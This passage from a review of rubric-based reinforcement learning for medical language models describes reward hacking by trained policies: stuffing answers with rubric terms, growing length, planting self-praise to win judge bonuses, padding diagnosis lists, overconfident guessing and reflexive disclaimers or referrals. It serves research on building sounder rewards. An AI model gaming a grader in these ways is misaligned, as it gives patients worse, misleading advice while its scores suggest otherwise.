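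The 4B model's coverage score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 out of 100, while its appropriateness score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The 8B model's coverage rose from 31.4 to 36.4, and its appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline came early. In a rerun of the 4B experiment with more frequent checkpoints, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps. Medical knowledge changed much less. On MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam, the 4B model's score fell from 65.2% to 62.6%, and the 8B model's score hardly changed.

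The shortest prompts give the clearest examples. One user writes only "My baby has a fever." The first of two physician criteria for the reply requires enough urgency without alarm, and an emergency referral brief enough not to distract the parent from seeking care. The second requires the model to seek the information it needs or give advice for each likely situation. The trained model replied with 10,890 characters and met neither criterion. In a reply to another user, the advice to call 911 first appears after 2,165 characters, or roughly 350 words.

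A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored both measures, and no clinician read these answers. When its verdicts were compared with the physician labels published with HealthBench, it scored 0.62 on balanced F1, which weighs "met" and "not met" equally. The average physician scored 0.65. The model matched physicians on emergency referrals (0.65 for both) but scored well below them on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). Appropriateness is therefore a reasonable stand-in for physicians' verdicts on those 34 criteria, but it doesn't measure whether the advice would have helped.

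### Editing answers before training

If the weighted sum is at fault, it should favour the wrong changes to an answer even before training starts. To test this, the researchers took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical prompts and edited them in several ways. They measured how the edits changed the reward under the weighted sum and under a version that groups the same criteria and requires every criterion in a group to be met.

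| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the general topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Satisfy a criterion in part | +2.2 | +1.1 |
| Recommend a needless, high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

Rewording alone moves the reward by about a point, so smaller changes mean little. Under the weighted sum, naming an item adds 7.3 points, about as much as meeting two average criteria, while deleting the key advice lowers the reward by only 0.9. An answer that drops the decision and adds a medical term therefore scores higher than the original. Recommending a risky test that the patient doesn't need doesn't lower the reward, because no criterion penalizes it.

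Deleting the key advice lowers the score suspiciously little. With about 30 criteria, an average one is worth around 3 points, and key advice should be worth at least that. Perhaps many of the untrained model's answers never earned credit for that advice. Or the judge may have kept giving credit after the advice was deleted, as judges did in at least 70% of cases in Fan and Yoon's deletion test. Grouping can't fix a judge mistake like that, which would fit the result here, where grouping left the drop in score almost unchanged.

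Yes-or-no grading also fails to penalize wrong guesses, since a wrong statement and a missing one both earn zero. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead scores each criterion +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content. With the same criteria, Qwen3-4B's score on the hardest HealthBench conversations rose from 32.7 to 36.4, and its average over six medical benchmarks rose from 49.3 to 51.5. The researchers ran each version once, so part of the difference could be due to chance.

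### Changing one thing at a time

To test whether the weighted sum causes the decline, the researchers trained the 4B model again with one change at a time, keeping the wording of the criteria fixed. Two of the changes affect only how the criteria become a reward. One groups the criteria, and the other uses the implicit aggregation of Gunjal and colleagues, which produces a single mark for the whole checklist.

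| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall mark | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| Sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Sum, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Sum, KL penalty of 0.01 | 27.9 | 27.7 | 12,300 |
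| Sum, KL penalty of 0.04 | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |

Longer answers may be less appropriate simply because of their length, and some HealthBench evaluations now deduct points for it. Halving the length limit made answers 42% shorter but hardly improved appropriateness. These answers were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so this run can't rule out harm from the first few thousand extra characters. The policy trained on one overall mark is better evidence, because it wrote far more than the shortened policy and still scored almost 10 points higher. Longer answers seem to let the policy meet more criteria, and shortening them doesn't remove the incentive to collect criteria.

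Rubric training doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang and colleagues' model averaged 364 tokens (short pieces of text) per answer after training, down from 683 before. They warn that a model can still take shortcuts when its answers are short.

A KL penalty of 0.01 for drifting from the starting model left appropriateness low and removed most of the gain in coverage. A penalty of 0.04 nearly restored appropriateness, but coverage was then only 1.8 points above the starting model's. The penalty works mostly by preventing the policy from learning, so its effect is not evidence that the reward is sound.

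For the reweighted run, the researchers tripled the weight of critical criteria, gave duplicate and formatting criteria no weight, and penalized needless tests. Appropriateness did not improve. With so many criteria, a policy can still earn more points by meeting enough of the others than by meeting a critical one. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues likewise found that reweighting did worse than ordinary training.

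One experiment checked whether RubricHub's data caused the collapse by fine-tuning the model on RubricHub's example answers, without reinforcement learning. Each example was the highest-scoring of six attempts under a rubric. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, above the untrained model, and coverage on HealthBench was 35.1. Imitating answers that score well on rubrics therefore did not reduce appropriateness in this experiment, and the collapse appeared only when the model was trained by reinforcement learning to raise its rubric scores. Fine-tuning did lower other scores, including a 12-point drop on a science exam for the 8B model.

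The decline also appeared when other models replaced DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluating judge, but its size depended heavily on the judge. Under GPT-5.6-luna, which ranked eleven models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, appropriateness fell from 33.7 before training to 14.4 after it. Under Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the training judge, it fell only from 78.0 to 69.8. Every reinforcement learning run used Doubao-mini as its training judge, so these comparisons don't show how much that judge's mistakes contributed to the decline.

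### ProRubric

The researchers' repair, ProRubric, sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups called dimensions, which follow the stages of handling a case. In clinical triage these are ruling out emergencies, planning tests and deciding what the patient should do next. For dimension k,

Sₖ = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

reward = Σ (Wₖ × Sₖ) / Σ Wₖ

Here, q is 1 if the answer meets a positive criterion or avoids the fault in a negative one, and 0 otherwise. The product is 1 only if every q is 1. Wₖ is the total weight of the criteria in the dimension, with negative weights counted as positive.

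This changes how much the policy gains from learning each criterion. In the headache example, suppose the policy suggests water and a dark room 90% of the time each, but warns against aspirin only 10% of the time. Under the sum, going from never suggesting water to always suggesting it adds 3/35, or 8.6 points out of 100, whatever else the answer contains. Under the product, if the three are independent, the same change adds 11/35 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 2.8 points. Going from never to always warning about aspirin adds 14 points under the sum but 25 under the product, because the answer usually meets the other two criteria.

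Before training, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rewrites each group of criteria as a short paragraph. The judge returns one verdict on the whole paragraph, so no program multiplies separate verdicts. Each paragraph ends with a failure clause, which describes something that voids the dimension however good the rest of the answer is, such as delaying urgent care. In the edit test, a needless test lowered the score by 5.8 points with these clauses, compared with 1.4 points with grouping alone.

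ProRubric raised the 4B model's appropriateness score from 26.0 to 36.8 and its coverage score from 32.1 to 35.0. It raised the 8B model's appropriateness score from 29.5 to 45.8. A model trained with ProRubric answered "My baby has a fever" in 5,277 characters and met both criteria. ProRubric did slightly worse than the weighted sum on a test of literature questions that calls for exhaustive lists.

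Most parts of the method are optional. Giving one overall mark on the original checklist did as well, within the margin of error, and grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered 8.9 points. Removing the failure clauses lowered the score by 2.3 points. Allowing partial credit within each dimension gave a score of 36.3, so the strict all-or-nothing rule isn't essential. Merging everything into one dimension gave 36.9 but lowered coverage, probably because about two thirds of the groups of answers then received identical rewards, which gave the policy nothing to learn from. None of the versions that improved appropriateness scored each criterion alone and added up the results.

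ProRubric still ends 17 points below the untrained model, partly because its reward still adds up the scores for each dimension. In a training example about neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric turns 32 criteria into four dimensions worth 59, 118, 36 and 20 points. Emergency recognition is worth 59 of the 233 points, so an answer can fail it and still earn 75% of the reward. Likewise, if answer B in the headache example added a warning about aspirin, it would complete the home-care group and score 0.54, more than the answer that sends the person to hospital.

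Adding material therefore still increases the reward, and ProRubric's answers average 9,800 characters. When judging without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model's answers to ProRubric's in 33% of decided comparisons, while GPT-5.6-luna preferred them in 80%. The researchers describe the remaining gap as a trade-off, because the untrained model gives cautious answers that leave out much of what the rubrics require. But the fine-tuned model had higher appropriateness than the untrained one and about the same coverage as ProRubric, so better coverage doesn't have to reduce appropriateness.

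### Strict rules and partial credit

Other work disagrees about how strict the rule should be. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, mark some criteria as prerequisites for others. Their method, GEAR, reduces a criterion's credit when its prerequisite is probably unmet:

adjusted credit = p × (q + (1 − q) × λ)

Here, p is the judge's score for the criterion, q is the estimated chance that the prerequisite holds, and λ is the share of credit the answer keeps if the prerequisite fails. λ is 0.6 for a weak prerequisite and 0.2 for a strong one. Suppose an answer describes the hospital's tests well (p = 0.9) but probably doesn't tell the patient to go there (q = 0.1). With a strong prerequisite, its credit for that description falls from 0.9 to about 0.25.

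On 500 HealthBench conversations, Qwen2.5-7B scored 56.7 after training on the plain sum, 54.6 with the strict version, which removes all dependent credit when a prerequisite is unmet, and 62.9 with GEAR. The strict version probably scored lowest because one mistake by the judge can cancel several correct verdicts. On 300 human-labelled dependencies, it kept 23% of the credit that answers had properly earned, compared with 65% for GEAR. The HealthBench results are rubric scores, so they reflect coverage more than appropriateness.

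Strict scoring may be justified where a single error can kill. *ProMedical* (2026) reports lower safety compliance when a deduction replaces a strict safety veto. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward on image questions to zero if any essential criterion fails. *HealthCraft* (Dent, 2026) does the same for safety-critical criteria in simulated emergency medicine, where models often meet 10 of 11 criteria and still score zero.

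Dent warns against using that reward for training as it stands. In a pilot, models met 92.9% of the criteria that required restraint, such as not ordering a drug, so a policy might meet these criteria by doing very little. A strict gate could also leave the policy with nothing to learn from when every answer in a group scores zero.

### Medicine compared with other fields

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* also uses separate policies for science, dialogue and writing. HealthBench's criteria don't fit these fields, so DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored appropriateness on four general criteria: whether the answer addresses the main request first, suits the person's situation, leaves out unhelpful or repeated material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The last two columns show the edit test results with the weighted sum.

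| Field | Appropriateness before | Change with sum | Change with ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for unrequested detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 50.0 | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | 52.2 | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | 45.6 | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | 38.9 | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medical criteria give the most credit for merely naming a concept, and medical answers decline most, as the criterion-stuffing explanation predicts. That explanation doesn't fit science, where criteria often require a derivation and naming a concept earns no credit. The policy instead adds real but unrequested detail to science answers. This helps explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the trained science answers in blind comparisons even though their appropriateness fell. They were more complete, and the extra length did not outweigh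 that when the model judged each answer as a whole.

Writing fits this pattern less well, because unrequested detail is rewarded about as much there as in dialogue, yet appropriateness rises. The researchers don't explain why. They also can't separate the effect of the field from the effect of how its rubrics are built, since science has 7.5 criteria per prompt and the other fields have 27 to 32.

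### Aggregation or missing criteria

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* attributes the decline that remains under a good judge to faults that the rubric doesn't mention. The grouping experiment shows that this can't be the full explanation in medicine, because the decline was 8.9 points smaller when identically worded criteria had to be met together. But in science, grouping the criteria or using an overall mark recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric, with its rewritten criteria, recovered 7.5.

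The same experiments also give direct evidence that missing criteria contribute to the problem. The researchers added one criterion to every medical checklist, which checked whether the answer addressed the question, stayed in scope and suited the person. Under the ordinary weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, nearly as much as with grouping, and coverage didn't fall. Adding the criterion to ProRubric raised appropriateness from 36.8 to 43.1. The two changes together gain almost as much as the sum of their separate gains, so they probably address different problems.

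The added criterion closely resembles the physician criteria used for the test, so the researchers don't count it as part of ProRubric. It also seems to work mainly by discouraging length. The judge marked it unmet in 54% of the untrained model's answers, in 57% of those answers without their key sentence, and in 82% with rubric terms added. Ryu and colleagues gained much less from general criteria on similar prompts, though they used a different judge and measured preferences judged without a rubric.

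ProRubric's failure clauses make it even harder to separate the effect of better criteria from the effect of combining them differently, because a clause against needless tests is itself a criterion that was missing. Lv and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by writing the prerequisites into the wording of each criterion and still scoring answers by a plain sum. This raised the average score across medical, legal and writing benchmarks from 66.5 to 70.2, while GEAR, which changes the aggregation, reached 73.3. Clearer criteria therefore accounted for slightly more than half of the gain, and the change in aggregation accounted for the rest.

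Even with the extra criterion, ProRubric leaves the medical policy 11 points below the untrained model. The training judge may account for some of that gap. Before training, Doubao-lite passed 27.5% of all the positive physician criteria while DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed the same ones. After training on the weighted sum, that share was between 44% and 46%. The policy had apparently become better at satisfying judges like the one used to train it.

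## Confident tone and hedging

A policy can also raise its score by changing how certain it sounds. A judge can't tell from "this is a tension headache" whether the model is right nine times in ten when it writes that, or only five. The judge also can't tell whether "this could have several causes" reflects real doubt or a habit. Overconfidence and evasive hedging both exploit the same gap in the reward, which is that wording about certainty affects the score whether or not it matches the model's chance of being right.

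### A hard question about a blood thinner

In an invented example, a son writes: "My mother is 84 and has atrial fibrillation. She has just come home after a bleeding stomach ulcer, and the hospital stopped her blood thinner. Should she start it again?" Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes. The blood thinner makes a stroke less likely but another bleed more likely. Doctors usually restart the drug eventually, but the right time depends on how severe the bleed was, how well the ulcer is healing and how likely she is to have a stroke, none of which the son mentions.

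Suppose a man asks when a woman should restart her blood thinner after a bleed. A confident answer tells him she should restart it tomorrow. An evasive answer says that blood thinners have benefits and risks, that the decision depends on her own risks, and that he should consult her doctor. A careful answer says that she will probably need the drug again, but that the date depends on her risk of another bleed, which the hospital team can judge. It tells him to ring the team today and ask for a date, and says she should not restart the drug before then.

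The evasive and careful answers both hedge, and both send him to a doctor. But the careful answer explains what is unknown and what to do in the meantime, and its hedge would shrink if he supplied the missing facts. The evasive answer would fit almost any question about any drug. A plausible rubric barely registers the difference:

| Criterion | Points | Confident | Evasive | Careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
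| Says she will probably need the drug again | 6 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Says the decision depends on her own risks | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Recommends consulting her doctor | 5 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Gives a date for restarting | 4 | Yes | No | No |

The confident and evasive answers each score 10 of 20, and the careful answer scores 16. The policy can score higher by joining the two bad answers: "She should restart it tomorrow. The decision depends on her own risks, so check with her doctor." The combined answer meets all four criteria and scores 20, because none of them covers whether tomorrow is a sensible date.

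### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Ordinary test scoring rewards a model for sounding surer than it should. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right scores p points on average, and "I don't know" scores zero, so guessing gives a higher average score whenever p is above zero.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most benchmarks give no more credit for "I don't know" than for a wrong answer, and that tuning models to do well on them perpetuates confident falsehoods. The paper compares a model that answers "I don't know" when it is unsure with one that always guesses. Suppose both can answer 70 out of 100 questions correctly without guessing, and one guess in five is right. The first model scores 70, while the second scores 76 and makes 24 false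 statements. When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

GRPO can train a model to guess rather than admit ignorance if "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Suppose a model answers one question four times, with one lucky correct guess, two wrong guesses and one "I don't know". GRPO reinforces only the lucky guess and gives "I don't know" the same negative advantage as the wrong guesses.

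Deducting points for wrong answers can make guessing score worse than declining to answer. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses c points, and declining scores 0. A guess with probability p of being right then scores p − c(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above c/(1 + c). With a deduction of 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% sure. The threshold rises to 75% with a deduction of 3 points and 90% with a deduction of 9.

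Rubric criteria that award points for a specific dose or date work like a test that doesn't deduct points for wrong answers, unless the rubric also has a negative criterion for the particular wrong answer the model gives.

Further training can make models more truthful in some ways despite this incentive. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which training on human or AI feedback reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. They argue that scoring works against such gains when it never gives credit for admitting doubt.

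### Paying for confidence

Human preferences give confident wording a further advantage. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) measured which traits people favour in Chatbot Arena, a public site where users choose between two models' answers. On the paper's strength scale, more confident statements scored 0.10, almost the same as factual correctness at 0.11, while acknowledging limitations or uncertainty scored −0.05. The chats were general rather than medical, and confident answers may also be right more often, so the preference could be partly justified. But a reward model trained on such choices could easily learn to reward a confident tone as well as accuracy.

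Developers can also ask for confidence explicitly. *Beacon* (2025), a paper on excessive agreeableness in chatbots, includes an evaluator prompt with an "Anti-Hedging Override". Under this override, a clear, justified and confident stance is always better than an overly cautious one, and the evaluator's judgment "must reward conviction and directness". The prompt is a sensible response to answers that never take a position. If it were used as a training reward, though, the evaluator would have to identify when caution is excessive, which requires medical knowledge in the blood thinner case.

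In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted such preferences in a judge to see how a policy would exploit them. In their environment, CHERRL, one judge scores the answer against its rubric from 0 to 1, and a second judge checks only for one planted feature.

reward = rubric score + 0.5 × b

Here, b is 1 if the answer contains the feature and 0 otherwise. An answer that scores 0.45 on the rubric and has the feature gets 0.95, which beats an answer that scores 0.90 without it. Because the rubric score and the bonus stay separate, the researchers can see when the policy starts to optimize for the bonus.

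They tested four features: particular words or phrases ("lexical"), a fixed structure ("format"), blessings and reassuring closings ("tone"), and praise for the answer itself. "Tone" in this experiment means politeness rather than certainty. Self-praise comes closest to unearned confidence, since the answer declares that it has met the user's needs. (Praise for the user is a separate problem.)

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Each run had one planted feature. They dated the onset of hacking to the step when the total reward had clearly diverged from the rubric score and the feature had become common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often.

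| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Odds ratio | Onset step | Benchmark score after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Tone | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

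The benchmark is HealthBench for the first three runs and IFBench, which tests instruction following, for the others. The untrained model scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. Training without a planted bonus raised these scores to 47.4 and 33.3.

Self-praise lowered performance the most in both settings. On HealthBench, it left the policy 11.3 points below the cleanly trained model and 6.7 below the untrained model. With each of the other features on HealthBench, the policy lost most of the gain from clean training but stayed slightly above its starting point.

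The researchers use the odds ratio to explain why some features take much longer to catch on. It compares the odds that a good answer (one with a rubric score above 0.5) contains the feature with the odds that a poor answer does, over the first 60 steps. If 4 of 100 good answers praise themselves and 7 of 100 poor ones do, the ratio is (4/96) / (7/93), or about 0.55. At that ratio, answers with the feature tend to have low rubric scores, which offsets part of the bonus. At a ratio near 1, there is no such offset. In each dataset, features with lower ratios caught on later.

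That pattern rests on three runs per dataset, and the ratio doesn't measure how common a feature is. A policy can't learn to repeat a feature it never writes, and Wang and colleagues give rarity as the likely reason no hacking appeared in the remaining two runs, which rewarded a reassuring tone on VerInstruct and a fixed format on HealthBench. They think longer training might have produced it. Ability also seems to affect how fast hacking spreads. When told to produce each feature, the untrained model produced self-praise 95% of the time but the required format only 66%. Among the runs where hacking appeared, it spread slowly only in the one that rewarded the format.

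Because the self-praise began late, a developer who inspected the answers at step 300 would have found little wrong, although the judge's preference for it had been there from the start. Wang and colleagues also used these runs to test an agent that searches training records for the point where the self-praise began.

A bonus of 0.5 is large, and nobody knows how much real judges over-reward confidence. A smaller bonus of 0.3 delayed the lexical onset on HealthBench from step 91 to step 133 but didn't prevent it. The researchers don't report results for smaller bonuses. The "clean" score also comes from a language model. Two of the researchers compared its scores with their own at 24 training steps, and the average difference was 0.095 on the 0-to-1 scale.

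A general benchmark may not reveal this kind of reward hacking. Among the VerInstruct runs, the self-praising policy scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, a chat test in which a language model compares answers, while the cleanly trained one scored 8.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the model comparing the answers also rewards some of these habits. Among the HealthBench runs, the self-praising policy scored lower than the cleanly trained one, 8.5 to 10.6.

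### Removing criteria that reward caution

The preference for confident answers can also enter through the rubric. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) describes a Handshake AI system in which language models write rubrics, add missing criteria and then prune weak ones. One pruning step looks for criteria that an evasive answer could pass and a more engaged answer might fail. Its prompt tells the model to flag criteria that reward "epistemic hedging", such as "I don't know" or "data unavailable", over making reasonable assumptions and producing a usable analysis.

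The prompt's example replaces the criterion "Labels any assumed values as assumptions" with a test of whether the answer "States the assumed value and applies it consistently throughout the calculation". This makes sense for a financial model, because a reader wants a worked figure and can see what went into it. In medicine the label may matter more than the figure, because a parent who reads a dose calculated for a 20-kilogram child needs to know that the weight was a guess.

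The prompt also flags prohibitions because an answer with no content passes them automatically. Its example of a bad criterion is "Does not fabricate data". Removing prohibitions would give even more weight to presence criteria, which already carry most of it. In the blood thinner case, this could remove a criterion that credits the answer for saying the date is unknown but keep the one that asks for a date.

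Rubricon also contains rules that have the opposite effect. The pruning prompt exempts necessary safety criteria and prohibitions that guard against a common misconception. Another prompt warns against demanding specific facts that the question doesn't supply, because a judge who only checks for their presence will "reward hallucination and punish responses that flag the gap". Such a criterion should be dropped, or reworded so that the correct behaviour passes.

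A numerical filter may matter as much as the wording. Rubricon removes a criterion if the weaker of two models passes it over 10 percentage points more often than the stronger one. Suppose a criterion credits an answer for saying that the patient's kidney function is unknown. The weaker model says so in two of three answers because it hedges about everything, and the stronger model says so in two of five. The weaker model's pass rate is about 27 points higher, so Rubricon would remove the criterion even if every clinician wanted it.

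A Qwen3.5-9B policy trained with rubrics from the full system scored 4.5% higher on HealthBench than one trained with rubrics from the best rival generator. Because that comparison tests the whole system, it can't show whether the rule against hedging helps or harms medical answers.

### Long lists and vague diagnoses

Hedging can also earn reward. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), which concerns general chat, lists overcautious answers among the results of optimizing a policy too far against a reward model trained on human preferences. *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Hua, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a clear medical example in a model trained to diagnose disease from tissue samples.

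The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, reads a patient's history and a description of the tissue under the microscope. It lists up to ten possible diagnoses in order of likelihood and requests further tests. After seeing simulated results, it gives a final diagnosis. Each of the 959 training cases has a confirmed diagnosis, but a larger model must decide whether any item on the list matches it.

Hua and colleagues found two ways in which models exploited this. Models added rare diseases to their answers in every case to increase the chance of a match, even when a disease was impossible for the patient's sex. They also named categories so broad that the judge accepted them as a match for many diseases. Both are hedges because they make the answer cover more possibilities without adding information about the patient.

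A right-or-wrong reward encourages long lists because a correct guess in tenth place earns as much as one in first place. Hua and colleagues replaced it with a reward that depends on the position i of the correct diagnosis and the length n of the list:

reward = e^(−i/τ) / (e^(−1/τ) + e^(−2/τ) + … + e^(−n/τ))

The setting τ controls how steeply the reward falls as the correct diagnosis moves down the list. With τ at 1.5, a list of three with the correct diagnosis first earns 0.56. Adding seven diseases to the end lowers that to 0.49. If the correct diagnosis is in tenth place, the list earns about 0.001. Padding a list to catch the correct diagnosis therefore earns almost nothing, but it still lowers the reward only slightly when the correct diagnosis is already first.

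| Reward | Average length of first list | Correct diagnosis on first list | Correct final diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 9.56 | 62.4% | 31.4% |
| τ = 0.8 throughout | 8.66 | 65.2% | 32.5% |
| τ = 1.5 throughout | 7.25 | 57.2% | 31.6% |
| τ = 0.8 first, 1.5 after test results | 7.39 | 64.8% | 38.2% |

The lists grew almost to the limit of ten under right-or-wrong scoring. The mixed setting shortened them by two items, and the model still found the correct diagnosis slightly more often. This setting also treats hedging sensibly. Extra possibilities barely lower the reward before the test results (from 0.73 to 0.71 in the same example with τ at 0.8), and afterwards the reward pushes the model to commit.

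A separate penalty deals with the two hacks directly. The judge is instructed to reject a list that contains a disease contradicting the true diagnosis, such as testicular cancer when the patient has ovarian cancer, or a disease that doesn't exist. To catch vague categories, the judge also sees a list of related diagnoses that doctors considered in the original case. A candidate that fits most of them is too broad to count. The policy loses 0.3 points if its list has any of these faults.

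The penalty doesn't prevent some kinds of padding. A rare disease that is very unlikely doesn't contradict anything, so including it isn't penalized. Only 384 of the 959 cases came with a list of related diagnoses, so the judge often had nothing to compare a vague category against. The published comparisons vary the shape of the reward and don't isolate the penalty's effect.

The trained model still hedges in the paper's examples. In one, the patient has a history of liver cancer, a rising tumour marker and a mass in the floor of the mouth whose cells resemble liver cells and contain bile. The model correctly puts liver cancer first, then lists eight more diagnoses. One of them is "metastatic cancer", and four others repeat earlier items with "metastatic" in front.

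### Disclaimers and reflexive referral

"I am not a doctor" and "consult a healthcare professional" are the easiest hedges to add because they fit every answer, so a policy might include one in every response. Mahmoud and colleagues' policy learned these hedges most readily under the strong judge.

Suppose that, out of 100 prompts, 40 have rubrics that give 5 points for telling the person to see a doctor, and 5 have rubrics that deduct 5 points for an unnecessary referral. A policy that always refers scores 175 points, while a policy that refers exactly when needed scores 200. Always referring therefore gets seven eighths of the available points without any assessment of the patient, and learning to tell the cases apart adds only the remaining eighth.

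Advice that never varies gives the reader no information. If 10 people in 100 need to see a doctor today and the model tells all 100 to go, a person who receives that advice still has a one in ten chance of needing it. If the model tells only 30 people to go, including all 10 who need to, the chance rises to one in three, and the advice is worth acting on.

Frequent referral can still be right, because missing an emergency is much worse than an unnecessary visit. If it is 50 times as bad, the model should refer whenever the chance of an emergency is above 1 in 51, or about 2%, even though most of the people it refers will turn out to be fine. A referral is reflexive if the model would have given it at any level of risk. Detecting this requires comparing answers across patients with different risks, so a judge who sees only one answer can't do it.

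### Rewarding an honest probability

Unwarranted confidence and excessive hedging would both decrease if the reward depended on how well a model's stated confidence matched its results. At present the two can differ widely. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), AI agents finished a task and then estimated how likely they were to have succeeded. Gemini's estimate was 77%, but its success rate was 22%. These agents were carrying out tasks rather than giving advice.

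A proper scoring rule is a formula under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating its true probability. The best-known example is the Brier score. The model states a probability q that its answer is right, and y is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (q − y)². If the true chance is p, the average penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The stated probability, q, appears only in the last term, which is zero when q equals p and grows as q moves away from p in either direction. Overconfidence and excessive hedging therefore both increase the penalty. A penalty equal to the absolute difference between q and y lacks this property. The table compares it with the Brier score for an answer that is right 70% of the time.

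| Stated probability | Average Brier penalty | Average plain gap |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The Brier penalty is lowest at the honest 70%, whereas the plain gap is lowest at 100% and so would train the model to exaggerate. If the agents always forecast 77% and succeed 22% of the time, their average Brier penalty is 0.47. A constant forecast of 22%, matching their success rate, would lower it to 0.17.

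A model also gets a better Brier score if it tells cases apart, which matters for disclaimers. Suppose 10 of 100 people have a serious illness. A model that gives everyone a 10% chance is perfectly calibrated, but its average penalty is 0.09. A model that identifies 20 people with a 45% chance and 80 with a 1.25% chance is just as well calibrated, and its average penalty is 0.06.

Used alone as a training reward, the Brier score has a loophole. The policy can give an answer it knows to be wrong, state a probability of 0%, and avoid any penalty. Adding a point for a correct answer closes it:

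reward = y − (q − y)²

The average reward is p² − (q − p)², where p is the probability that the answer is right and q is the probability the model states. The model does best by finding the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability honestly. If that answer has a 70% chance of being right, the model receives 0.49 for stating 70% and 0.40 for claiming 100%. It receives nothing for a deliberate error. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) also uses more than right-or-wrong rewards to train language models to reason about their uncertainty.

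### Calibration without an answer key

All of these formulas require y, which nobody can supply for most advice. A developer could use a judge's verdict in place of the truth, but the policy would then learn to predict the judge's verdicts. Suppose the judge accepts 80 of every 100 medical statements of some kind, but only 60 are true. Under the Brier score, the policy would get the highest average reward by stating 80% confidence, which matches the judge's acceptance rate but is overconfident about whether the statements are true.

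The judge could instead decide whether each hedge is appropriate, but its verdicts may change when challenged. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, researchers disputed verdicts that nine frontier models had given on various kinds of text. On yes-or-no questions about hedging in political answers, the models reversed 54% of their verdicts when told that three independent reviewers, who were fictitious, disagreed. They reversed only 12% when the researchers expressed mild doubt.

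The 54% figure doesn't measure how often a judge would be wrong in training, because nobody disputes its verdicts there. Across all the grading tasks, the models changed only 2% to 9% of their verdicts when nobody pushed back. But a judge can give the same verdict every time and still be wrong about how much doubt a case deserves. The study couldn't test whether the verdicts on hedging were right, because the political questions had no accepted right answer.

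Some parts of a model's advice can be checked against a known answer, such as a drug interaction or a diagnosis that a later test confirms. Developers could apply a proper scoring rule to those parts, but the rule can't show whether a model that learns calibration on such questions would stay calibrated on open-ended advice.

The decision itself is harder to score. "She should wait a week before restarting the drug" isn't true or false the way a diagnosis is. She might have a stroke during that week even if waiting was the best choice, and no one will see what would have happened if she had restarted sooner. The best choice also depends on how she weighs a stroke against another bleed. A model could give accurate probabilities for both without telling her son what she should do.

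## Legal advice: citations, legal vocabulary and missing answers

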